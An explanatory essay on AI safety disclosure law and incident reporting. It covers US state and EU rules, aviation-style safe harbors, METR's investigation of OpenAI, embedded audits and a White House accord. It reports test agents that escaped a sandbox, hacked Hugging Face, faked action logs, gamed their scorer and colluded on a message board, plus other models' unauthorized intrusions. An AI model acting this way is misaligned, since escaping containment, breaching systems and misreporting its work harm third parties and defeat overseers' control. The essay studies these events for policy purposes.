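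The law also has to specify a good test. Suppose the developer can instead run a test that costs 0.5 units and catches only one in six unsafe models. Its model will fail this test 5% of the time, so the expected loss from bad publicity falls from 6 units to 1, and the developer averages 82 − 0.5 − 1 = 80.5. The developer will choose this test over the thorough one even if customers know how weak it is. Customers will pay less for a model that has passed, but the model will pass more often, and the two effects cancel out.

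The American laws only partly require developers to test their models. Each developer must describe in its framework how it decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, and it breaks the law if it doesn't follow that process. The developer therefore decides much of what testing the law requires of it, and one that promises more has more ways to break the law. OpenAI faced a complaint over risk tiers it had volunteered to assign, and a rival with a vaguer framework could not have faced the same complaint. California requires developers to send quarterly summaries of "any assessment" of the risks from internal use, so a developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarize.

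The EU is stricter. The AI Act itself requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Officials can also ask for information and evaluate a model themselves. But they still have to decide which methods count as state of the art, and Stein-Perlman found that small changes to a test can multiply the score.

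Ordinary negligence law may fill some of the gap in the United States. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio. Most tugboats didn't have one either, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo lost without it. A court could use the same reasoning against a developer that skipped a cheap safety test, even if its rivals skipped it too.

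A firm can also follow every procedure and still avoid learning anything uncomfortable. Kierans and colleagues describe research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. The research found that the system encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while companies complied with formal procedures. An AI regulator that only counts completed tests could encourage the same habit.

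### Whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable

Another weakness of legal duties is that they apply only to what their drafters thought to define, as the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face showed. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the breach and explains why OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report it.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents in the test ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model. Researchers had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking and had confined the agents to an isolated environment without internet access. The agents escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, then hacked into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. They seem to have done this without being told to. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16,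 and OpenAI revealed on July 21 that its agents were responsible.

Only California's law was in force, but the three states define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm of a kind the breach did not cause: death or injury after somebody steals or tampers with a model, death or injury after a developer loses control of one, and catastrophic harm.

The remaining category covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think each part of this is open to dispute:

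- The agents cheated on OpenAI's test with stolen answers, which may count as deceiving OpenAI. But they may simply have used every means available to finish the task, and the public didn't know whether they had tried to hide it.
- The breach happened during a test of hacking ability, but OpenAI had not designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company. This part of the definition is arguably met.
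- The attack caused limited financial harm and no injuries, so it is hard to show that it materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest part to satisfy.

A developer would often have to investigate an incident thoroughly to learn whether it met this definition, even though reporting is meant to get such incidents investigated. California's lawmakers also narrowed the definition before passing the bill, limiting some categories of incident to those that cause harm. The original wording might have covered an escape like this one.

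The EU code seems to fit the facts better. Under it, developers are supposed to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, within five days, even if nobody dies and the model doesn't deceive its developer. Whether the code applies is still uncertain, because the AI Act mainly regulates models on the European market and OpenAI hadn't released one of the two models.

Even a clear reporting duty in California would have produced very little information. A report has to give only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The public can't obtain the report through a records request, and from 2027 will get only an annual summary that doesn't name companies. OpenAI disclosed more than this in its voluntary statement, but Arnold and Llerena still wanted to know how strong the sandbox was, how OpenAI detected the breach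 and whether it had seen similar behavior before. OpenAI published its own findings in August, and METR also investigated.

OpenAI's openness is weak evidence that voluntary disclosure works, because the victim had already gone public. If the agents had broken into a company that didn't notice, OpenAI could have kept quiet with much less risk. Arnold and Llerena make a version of the charge themselves, arguing that as long as reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones.

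They recommend that states require reports of incidents that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields, or that expose a failure of safety or security. They think that a law can cover more incidents if each report is brief, and that officials should be able to demand details when an incident looks serious. They also suggest combining companies' reports and removing names, so that no company suffers for finding a problem first.

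A broad definition, however, could produce too many reports. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If developers had to report every such attempt within 72 hours, officials would receive far more reports than they could read and could miss a serious one. New York's new office could reduce this problem by adjusting the rules as it learns which reports are useful.

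### Reports timed to releases

All four sets of rules require a report by the time a developer releases a model. Critics can easily enforce this deadline because they can see on release day whether a card is missing. Google would have had to publish its safety results for Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch if SB 53 had been in force and covered the model.

Developers are usually in a hurry to release a model, so safety staff may have only days for an assessment that needs weeks. METR and others have argued for regular reports for this reason. A developer that reports every three months can do the work at a sensible pace, and a competitor's launch won't affect the deadline.

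Release dates are also a poor guide to when a model becomes dangerous. The model that helped break into Hugging Face was unreleased, so a rule tied to release would not have required a public report on it. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, uses it internally and releases it in June. A release rule would require a report only after five months of use, while a quarterly rule would require one by the end of March. The release rule also gives a developer that expects the report to be embarrassing a reason to delay the release.

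The three states require quarterly summaries on internal use, but these are confidential. A developer in California can choose another "reasonable schedule" by writing to the state, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the state office to agree to the change. States could keep the release-day card for customers, who need to know about the product they are buying, and add a public version of the quarterly report after a delay of a few months. The delay would protect business plans, though it would be less acceptable if models improved so fast that the report described an obsolete one.

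### Telling different audiences different things

Reporting laws create a second record of what a company knew, which investors and customers can compare with what it told them. In *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) count 16 securities class actions related to AI in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2023. They expect the new laws to supply evidence for more such lawsuits.

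Their main example is Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car company. In October 2023 one of its cars hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, but it had a duty to give regulators a full account. The public learned about the dragging only after California suspended the company's permit. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge let key claims go ahead after comparing the company's public statements with the regulatory record.

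This kind of liability strengthens the case for mandatory disclosure. A developer that sends the state a frank incident report takes a risk if it then gives the public a more favorable account, even though the report is confidential. The penalty could be far more than $1 million, because it depends on how much investors lost.

Requiring disclosure by law could also make public statements vaguer. The judge in the Cruise case found the company's claim that its cars were "fully driverless" too loose to sue over, since reasonable investors would take it to mean only that no safety driver was in the car. But "Level 4 autonomy" has a technical definition, so investors could try to prove that claim false. Pao and colleagues advise companies to use plain, nontechnical language in public and to avoid words such as "all" and "every." They note that courts often treat general statements about safety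 as puffery, or sales talk that nobody should rely on.

A company that follows this advice will make fewer false claims, but also fewer claims that can be checked. Its framework will contain a paragraph under every required heading, but none will commit the company to much. Graded skeptics should give such boilerplate almost no weight, so readers learn almost nothing from a law that leads developers to publish it.

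Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic about the effect of liability. They argue that thorough safety records protect a responsible developer, and cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that such records can reduce a nuclear operator's legal exposure. Both views may be right, since a company can keep detailed records for a future trial while publishing as little as possible.

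Lawmakers can discourage boilerplate by asking for specific facts. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* notes that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what developers should disclose about the models they use internally, and it proposes a list. A developer would report how long its models typically work without human steering, what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and whether it has tried to make a model fool its monitors. These questions are much harder to answer with a slogan, and readers could compare companies' answers. Illinois has taken a small step in this direction by requiring machine-readable risk summaries.

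### Small firms and compelled speech

Some opponents think governments should require very little disclosure. In *AI Model Facts*, written for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, Perault argues that reporting rules fall hardest on small companies. Large companies have lawyers and policy staff to check disclosures for errors, but a startup may have neither and will have to take people away from building its product.

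This is a good objection to a rule that treats every developer alike, but the three state laws require less of smaller ones. A company with less than $500 million in revenue doesn't have to publish a framework or summarize its risk assessments. If it trains a model above the computing threshold, its release report needs only basic facts, including the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. The short fact sheet Perault proposes also includes the release date and supported languages, along with links to the terms of service. Smaller developers must also report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the civil penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large developers.

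Perault's constitutional objection is more serious. Under the First Amendment, the US government can generally make a company disclose commercial information if it is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the duty isn't too burdensome. Perault relies on two cases from the federal appeals court that covers California. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court blocked a rule that made online companies assess the risk of children encountering harmful material, even though the assessments went only to the government. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it blocked a law requiring social media companies to report on how they moderate content, because the companies would have had to express views on disputed political topics.

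Perault thinks a duty to speculate about future AI risks would fail for the same reasons. If courts agreed, developers could again choose not to disclose those risks, and how readers respond to what they publish would again matter a great deal. The requirement to file confidential summaries would also be at risk, since the *NetChoice* ruling shows that courts can block a reporting requirement even when the reports are private.

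California has won an early ruling on a different disclosure law, which requires developers to describe their training data. On March 4, 2026, a federal judge refused xAI's request to block that law while the case continues, reasoning that consumers could use the information to judge a model's quality. xAI has appealed, and the ruling doesn't settle whether the law is constitutional. A list of data sources is also easier to call factual than an assessment of catastrophic risk is.

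SB 53 is harder to challenge than a law that dictates developers' conclusions, because it lets each developer choose its own thresholds and then summarize assessments it has made. But a developer could still object that a framework for catastrophic risk forces it to take part in a debate it would rather avoid.

Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring developers to disclose their test results but not their conclusions. For example, a developer would have to report the fact that its model solved 70% of a set of hacking challenges, but could choose whether to add its judgment that the model poses no catastrophic risk. Skeptical readers would lose little if the developer left that judgment out, because they already discount it and need the results to form their own.

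## Protected reporting and outside investigation

A government that wants companies to disclose bad news can require them to report it or make reporting less risky. The United States has taken the second approach in aviation since 1975. Pilots who promptly report their own mistakes usually avoid punishment for them, and several proposals would offer AI developers similar protection.

### The bargain with pilots

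The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying in the United States, wanted to hear about near misses and small errors before they caused crashes. It concluded that people would report more freely to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rules.

Anyone, including pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers, can send NASA a form describing an incident. NASA stamps the strip with the sender's name, returns it as proof of filing and keeps no copy. It then removes identifying details from the report, alerts the FAA to anything urgent and publishes the lessons. The FAA promises not to ask who filed a report or use it as a basis for punishment.

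The FAA may still learn of a violation from another source. It can then make a formal finding against the pilot, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
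- The pilot reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot noticed it or should have noticed it.

NASA gives no anonymity to people who report crimes or accidents, and forwards those reports with the names attached.

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* using the system after flying into restricted airspace. Another radio call had drowned out part of an order to stay out, and Accascina mistook it for permission to enter. The mistake caused no harm, but the same confusion could kill someone.

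The FAA pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System and NASA runs it, so neither pilots nor airlines choose who reads the reports. NASA also bars its analysts from holding jobs with the FAA or an airline while they work on the system.

The waiver is valuable to a pilot only because the FAA might discover the violation anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a penalized pilot loses 50 units, the FAA notices one violation in five, and filing a report takes effort equal to 1 unit. A pilot who stays silent loses 10 units on average, compared with 1 for a pilot who reports. If the FAA never noticed violations, the waiver would give pilots no reason to file.

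Justin Philip Flores raised this problem in a comment on Accascina's article. Air traffic controllers can see an aircraft without the pilot's help, but the public mostly learns of AI incidents when a developer chooses to disclose them. Sometimes the developer doesn't know about an incident either, and then a waiver can't prompt it to report. After OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organizations' systems during testing, in incidents it had at first failed to detect.

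### Safe harbors for AI developers

The idea of copying the aviation system predates the 2026 incidents. In January 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* proposed a voluntary, confidential reporting hub for AI. Its forms would require very little information but accept as much as possible, and contributors could reveal their identity only to the hub's staff.

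Industry proposed its own version in August 2026. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), drafted by contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and others. Companies would report security incidents and near misses confidentially, and the exchange would use the reports to write advice for everyone. According to Cybersecurity Dive, members would have four business days to report an incident to the exchange and 30 days to publish preliminary findings, subject to legal and security constraints.

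SAFE cites the aviation system as a model but leaves out the waiver. It keeps existing legal obligations in place, which a private exchange couldn't suspend anyway. SAFE also has no equivalent of NASA. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that governments would take part only as "non-controlling observers," and the Linux Foundation doesn't say in its announcement who would pay. Accascina wants the exchange to keep reports confidential but make the lessons public by default, and doesn't want the company involved to be the sole judge of whether publication is safe.

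The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill that Representative Moran introduced in June 2026, would offer much stronger protection. Developers of the most capable models would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce about certain incidents within seven days, including a model's attempts to deceive its evaluators or gain unauthorized access to systems. They would also have to report near misses, where only luck prevented an incident. In exchange, nobody could use the report as evidence against the developer in court, and no federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it.

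The bill also penalizes developers for hiding incidents. The maximum penalty is $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation is a separate offense, so a developer that hid an incident for 100 days could owe up to $200 million, far more than California's law allows for one violation. The government would still have to discover the incident to impose the penalty.

In an earlier example, a developer would lose 8 units by reporting a fault and 12 if somebody else exposed it, so reporting was worthwhile only if the chance of exposure was above two thirds. If a safe harbor cut the loss from reporting to 3 units, reporting would be worthwhile at any chance above 25%. The daily fines would lower that threshold further by adding to the loss from exposure.

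Protection in court doesn't shield a developer from angry customers, so the developer also needs its report to stay confidential. Confidentiality is harder to achieve in AI than in aviation. Many pilots could have made the same mistake near the same airport, but so few companies could have lost control of a thousand advanced agents that removing a company's name from the report may not hide its identity. Moran's bill exempts reports from public-records laws but requires the secretary to tell ten congressional leaders about each one, so a developer might reasonably expect a leak.

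Skeptical readers would learn nothing directly from a secret report, but they would benefit if officials acted on it or published lessons drawn from many reports, as NASA does.

### When immunity protects carelessness

One objection to protected reporting is that a careless company could report every failure and never be penalized for any of them. Flores thought immunity for AI companies would be "a hard sell" to lawmakers after a series of escapes from test environments. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbor, as the backstop for a developer's other obligations.

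The objection is right that complete immunity would weaken the incentive to take precautions. Suppose a precaution costs a developer 5 units and cuts the chance of an incident from 20% to 5%, and that an incident brings 50 units of fines and damages. The developer loses 10 units on average without the precaution and 7.5 with it, so it takes the precaution. If reporting an incident cancelled all 50 units, the developer would save 5 units by skipping the precaution and reporting any incident that occurred.

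Now suppose reporting waives a 10-unit fine but leaves the developer owing 40 units to the people it harmed. The developer loses 8 units on average without the precaution and 7 with it, so it still has a reason to take the precaution. In this example, any liability above about 33 units is enough to give it that reason.

The FAA's conditions serve the same purpose by denying the waiver to pilots who break rules deliberately, have an accident or have a recent violation on their record. If lawmakers had copied these conditions for AI, OpenAI probably couldn't have claimed a waiver for the Hugging Face breach, because another company had already suffered a break-in. The waiver would mostly cover near misses, which are the incidents outsiders are least likely to discover on their own.

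Moran's bill sets no such conditions, so a developer could be reckless and still keep its report out of court. But the bill doesn't excuse the conduct itself, and a victim could still sue using evidence obtained independently of the report. Supporting material is protected only if the developer created it solely for the report, so ordinary test logs would remain available. The bill is weakest when nobody would have known about an incident without the report, since the developer could argue that any later evidence came from it.

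The two systems also treat ignorance differently. A pilot's ten days can start when the pilot should have noticed the violation, so a pilot gains nothing by not looking. The seven days in Moran's bill start when the developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that something reportable has happened, so they might never start for a developer that never reads its logs. Lawmakers could fix this by borrowing the FAA's wording.

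### Six days inside OpenAI

Even in a protected report, the developer describes its own failure. An outside investigator can check that description. The fullest public example of such a check is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on August 26, 2026, about the Hugging Face breach. For the investigation, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked at OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization.

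The visit was supposed to last two days. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually provided about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators also received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

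To check whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had sent them. They found the exact action that produced 93 of the messages and the likely sender of another six. OpenAI could therefore have withheld very little of the relevant activity in that period, unless it had also altered the collection of messages. This is a much stronger check than a reader of a system card can make.

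METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had test tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Early accounts had said they did it to steal answers.

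The investigation also provides evidence on whether the agents tried to hide what they did, which matters under California's definition of a reportable incident. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of the agent's actions, all of them small tests. In the cases METR saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer, not people. A few agents considered alerting a human, but METR found none that did.

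The investigators had to rely heavily on AI to read so much material. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made errors that they didn't catch for some time, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them deliberately. They couldn't question the main model, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it.

OpenAI also limited the investigation by choosing the dates it covered. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. The questions did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's earlier call for deeper investigations of serious incidents. METR had planned to examine how the misbehavior arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern, but neither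 was among the seven questions.

METR was free to describe the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other nonpublic information. For example, METR quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in its private report. OpenAI allowed thirty quotations in the public version, and METR paraphrased other passages. METR states on the first page that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, but that is better than having to rely on OpenAI alone.

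A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, criticized OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted outside investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates crashes, and wanted the law to require this if companies wouldn't agree to it.

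METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also depends on companies' permission to investigate. In a footnote, the investigators say they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

METR's admission is some of the clearest evidence that the fear behind the charge affects what people publish. In this case, the fear influenced the investigator as well as the developer. The admission is believable because METR had little to gain by making it. Readers should therefore allow for some softening of tone and emphasis, though they have less reason to doubt the counts and quotations.

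The investigation did little to make silence more costly, because OpenAI invited METR in only after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

### Publishing the evidence

A month after the investigation, Cotra argued that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, not just a verdict. There are no settled methods for measuring the risk that people lose control of AI, so an investigator who declares a company "safe" is making a series of difficult judgments. Readers may have to trust that the investigator isn't lying, but they shouldn't also have to trust all of those judgments.

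Cotra thinks published evidence would help AI companies copy one another's safety methods and let scientists outside the industry take part in setting standards. These scientists could suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have much less to gain from fast progress than the companies do, so they would probably weigh safety against speed differently.

Published evidence also lets readers judge the investigators, which matters most when the company under investigation chose them. A developer that wants a good verdict will prefer a lenient tester to a strict one. If testers publish only a one-word verdict, readers can't tell which kind the developer hired and should assume it was the lenient kind. The stricter tester can earn more trust when testers publish their methods and results.

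Cotra helped write METR's report and has an interest in defending it, but the argument doesn't depend on Cotra's word. The argument also reveals a gap in the report, which Cotra concedes. METR described its methods but didn't release its code or the prompts it gave its AI assistants, so outsiders can assess the investigation but can't rerun it.

### What a developer may redact

In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside a company with access like an employee's. The first was in March 2026, when a METR staff member spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its own agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host more. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* compares four ways to publish the results of such assessments.

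| Option | What the public learns | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not even that a review took place | No public pressure to fix problems |
| A statement | The developer, the purpose and the dates | Readers may mistake a review for a pass |
| A summary report | Scope, access, main findings, limits and recommendations | Readers can't judge the evidence |
| A detailed report | Methods, evidence and open questions as well | More work, more secrets at risk, and fewer willing developers |

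The paper recommends detailed reports at least every three months. It also discusses an exit clause that would let a developer block the findings as long as the public still learned the review's purpose and dates. This could persuade nervous developers to take part, but it would let them suppress the worst results.

A bare statement may still be useful, because developers can hide bad results partly when readers don't know whether any results exist, as Dye's model showed. Once a developer has announced a review, it can't pretend to have nothing to report, and skeptical readers can assume that blocked findings were bad. This works only if readers make that assumption, and many players in the laboratory disclosure game thought undisclosed results were better than they were.

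For summary and detailed reports, the paper favors a rule that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also proposed. The developer may redact material that would endanger security, is legally privileged or commercially sensitive, or is confidential to a third party, but may not redact a finding simply because it is unfavorable. The evaluator keeps control of the text and says whether any redaction affects the conclusions.

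Suppose an evaluator finds that a developer's monitoring system misses 40% of the misbehavior in a test. The developer could remove details that would help an attacker evade the system, but would have to leave in the 40% figure. It is harder to judge what counts as "commercially sensitive," because almost any bad result could cost a company customers. The rule will protect readers only if someone other than the developer decides what the phrase covers.

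The rule is narrower than the right OpenAI had over METR's report, but it wouldn't remove every legal risk. A federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a report it had commissioned from a security consultant about a data breach, so a developer that invites investigators in may be creating evidence for a future lawsuit. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that voluntary reviews could expose well-intentioned developers to such risks while shielding those that refuse them.

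The paper says evaluators should avoid significant commercial ties to the developer and any payment that depends on their findings. It also suggests rotating evaluators and requiring a waiting period before they take a job with a company they have assessed. But under a voluntary arrangement, the developer still decides whom to admit. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that, with only about five leading developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those by a new private industry.

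Permanent access for outside evaluators would do more than a single visit to deter developers from staying silent about incidents. Developers may invite one-off reviews when they expect good results, but evaluators who are always present can find an incident before the company has decided whether to disclose it. This makes the incident more likely to become public, provided the evaluators are free to publish what they find.

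### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business agreed to external audits on September 29, 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general). The accord also covers internal controls, internal audits and board oversight. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the commitments as voluntary, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving them legal force.

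The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on December 3. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor by December 31, but faces no penalty for missing the date. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also set a January date for board reviews.

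Each company hires its own auditor, so it can pick a lenient one. The dates announced so far don't include one for publishing an auditor's findings. If only managers and directors see the findings, the accord may improve safety inside the companies, but developers will be able to keep bad news from the public almost as easily as before.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology had warned about this kind of arrangement in September. She said in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) that outside testers can find faults but can't change a company's behavior by themselves. Companies also need to be required to fix what the testers find, and outsiders need a way to learn about failed checks.

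The accord has one advantage over a single company's promise, because no company has to be the only one reporting faults if all six are audited and publish comparable findings. From January, journalists and customers can ask each company who its auditor is and whether the auditor may publish without the company's permission.
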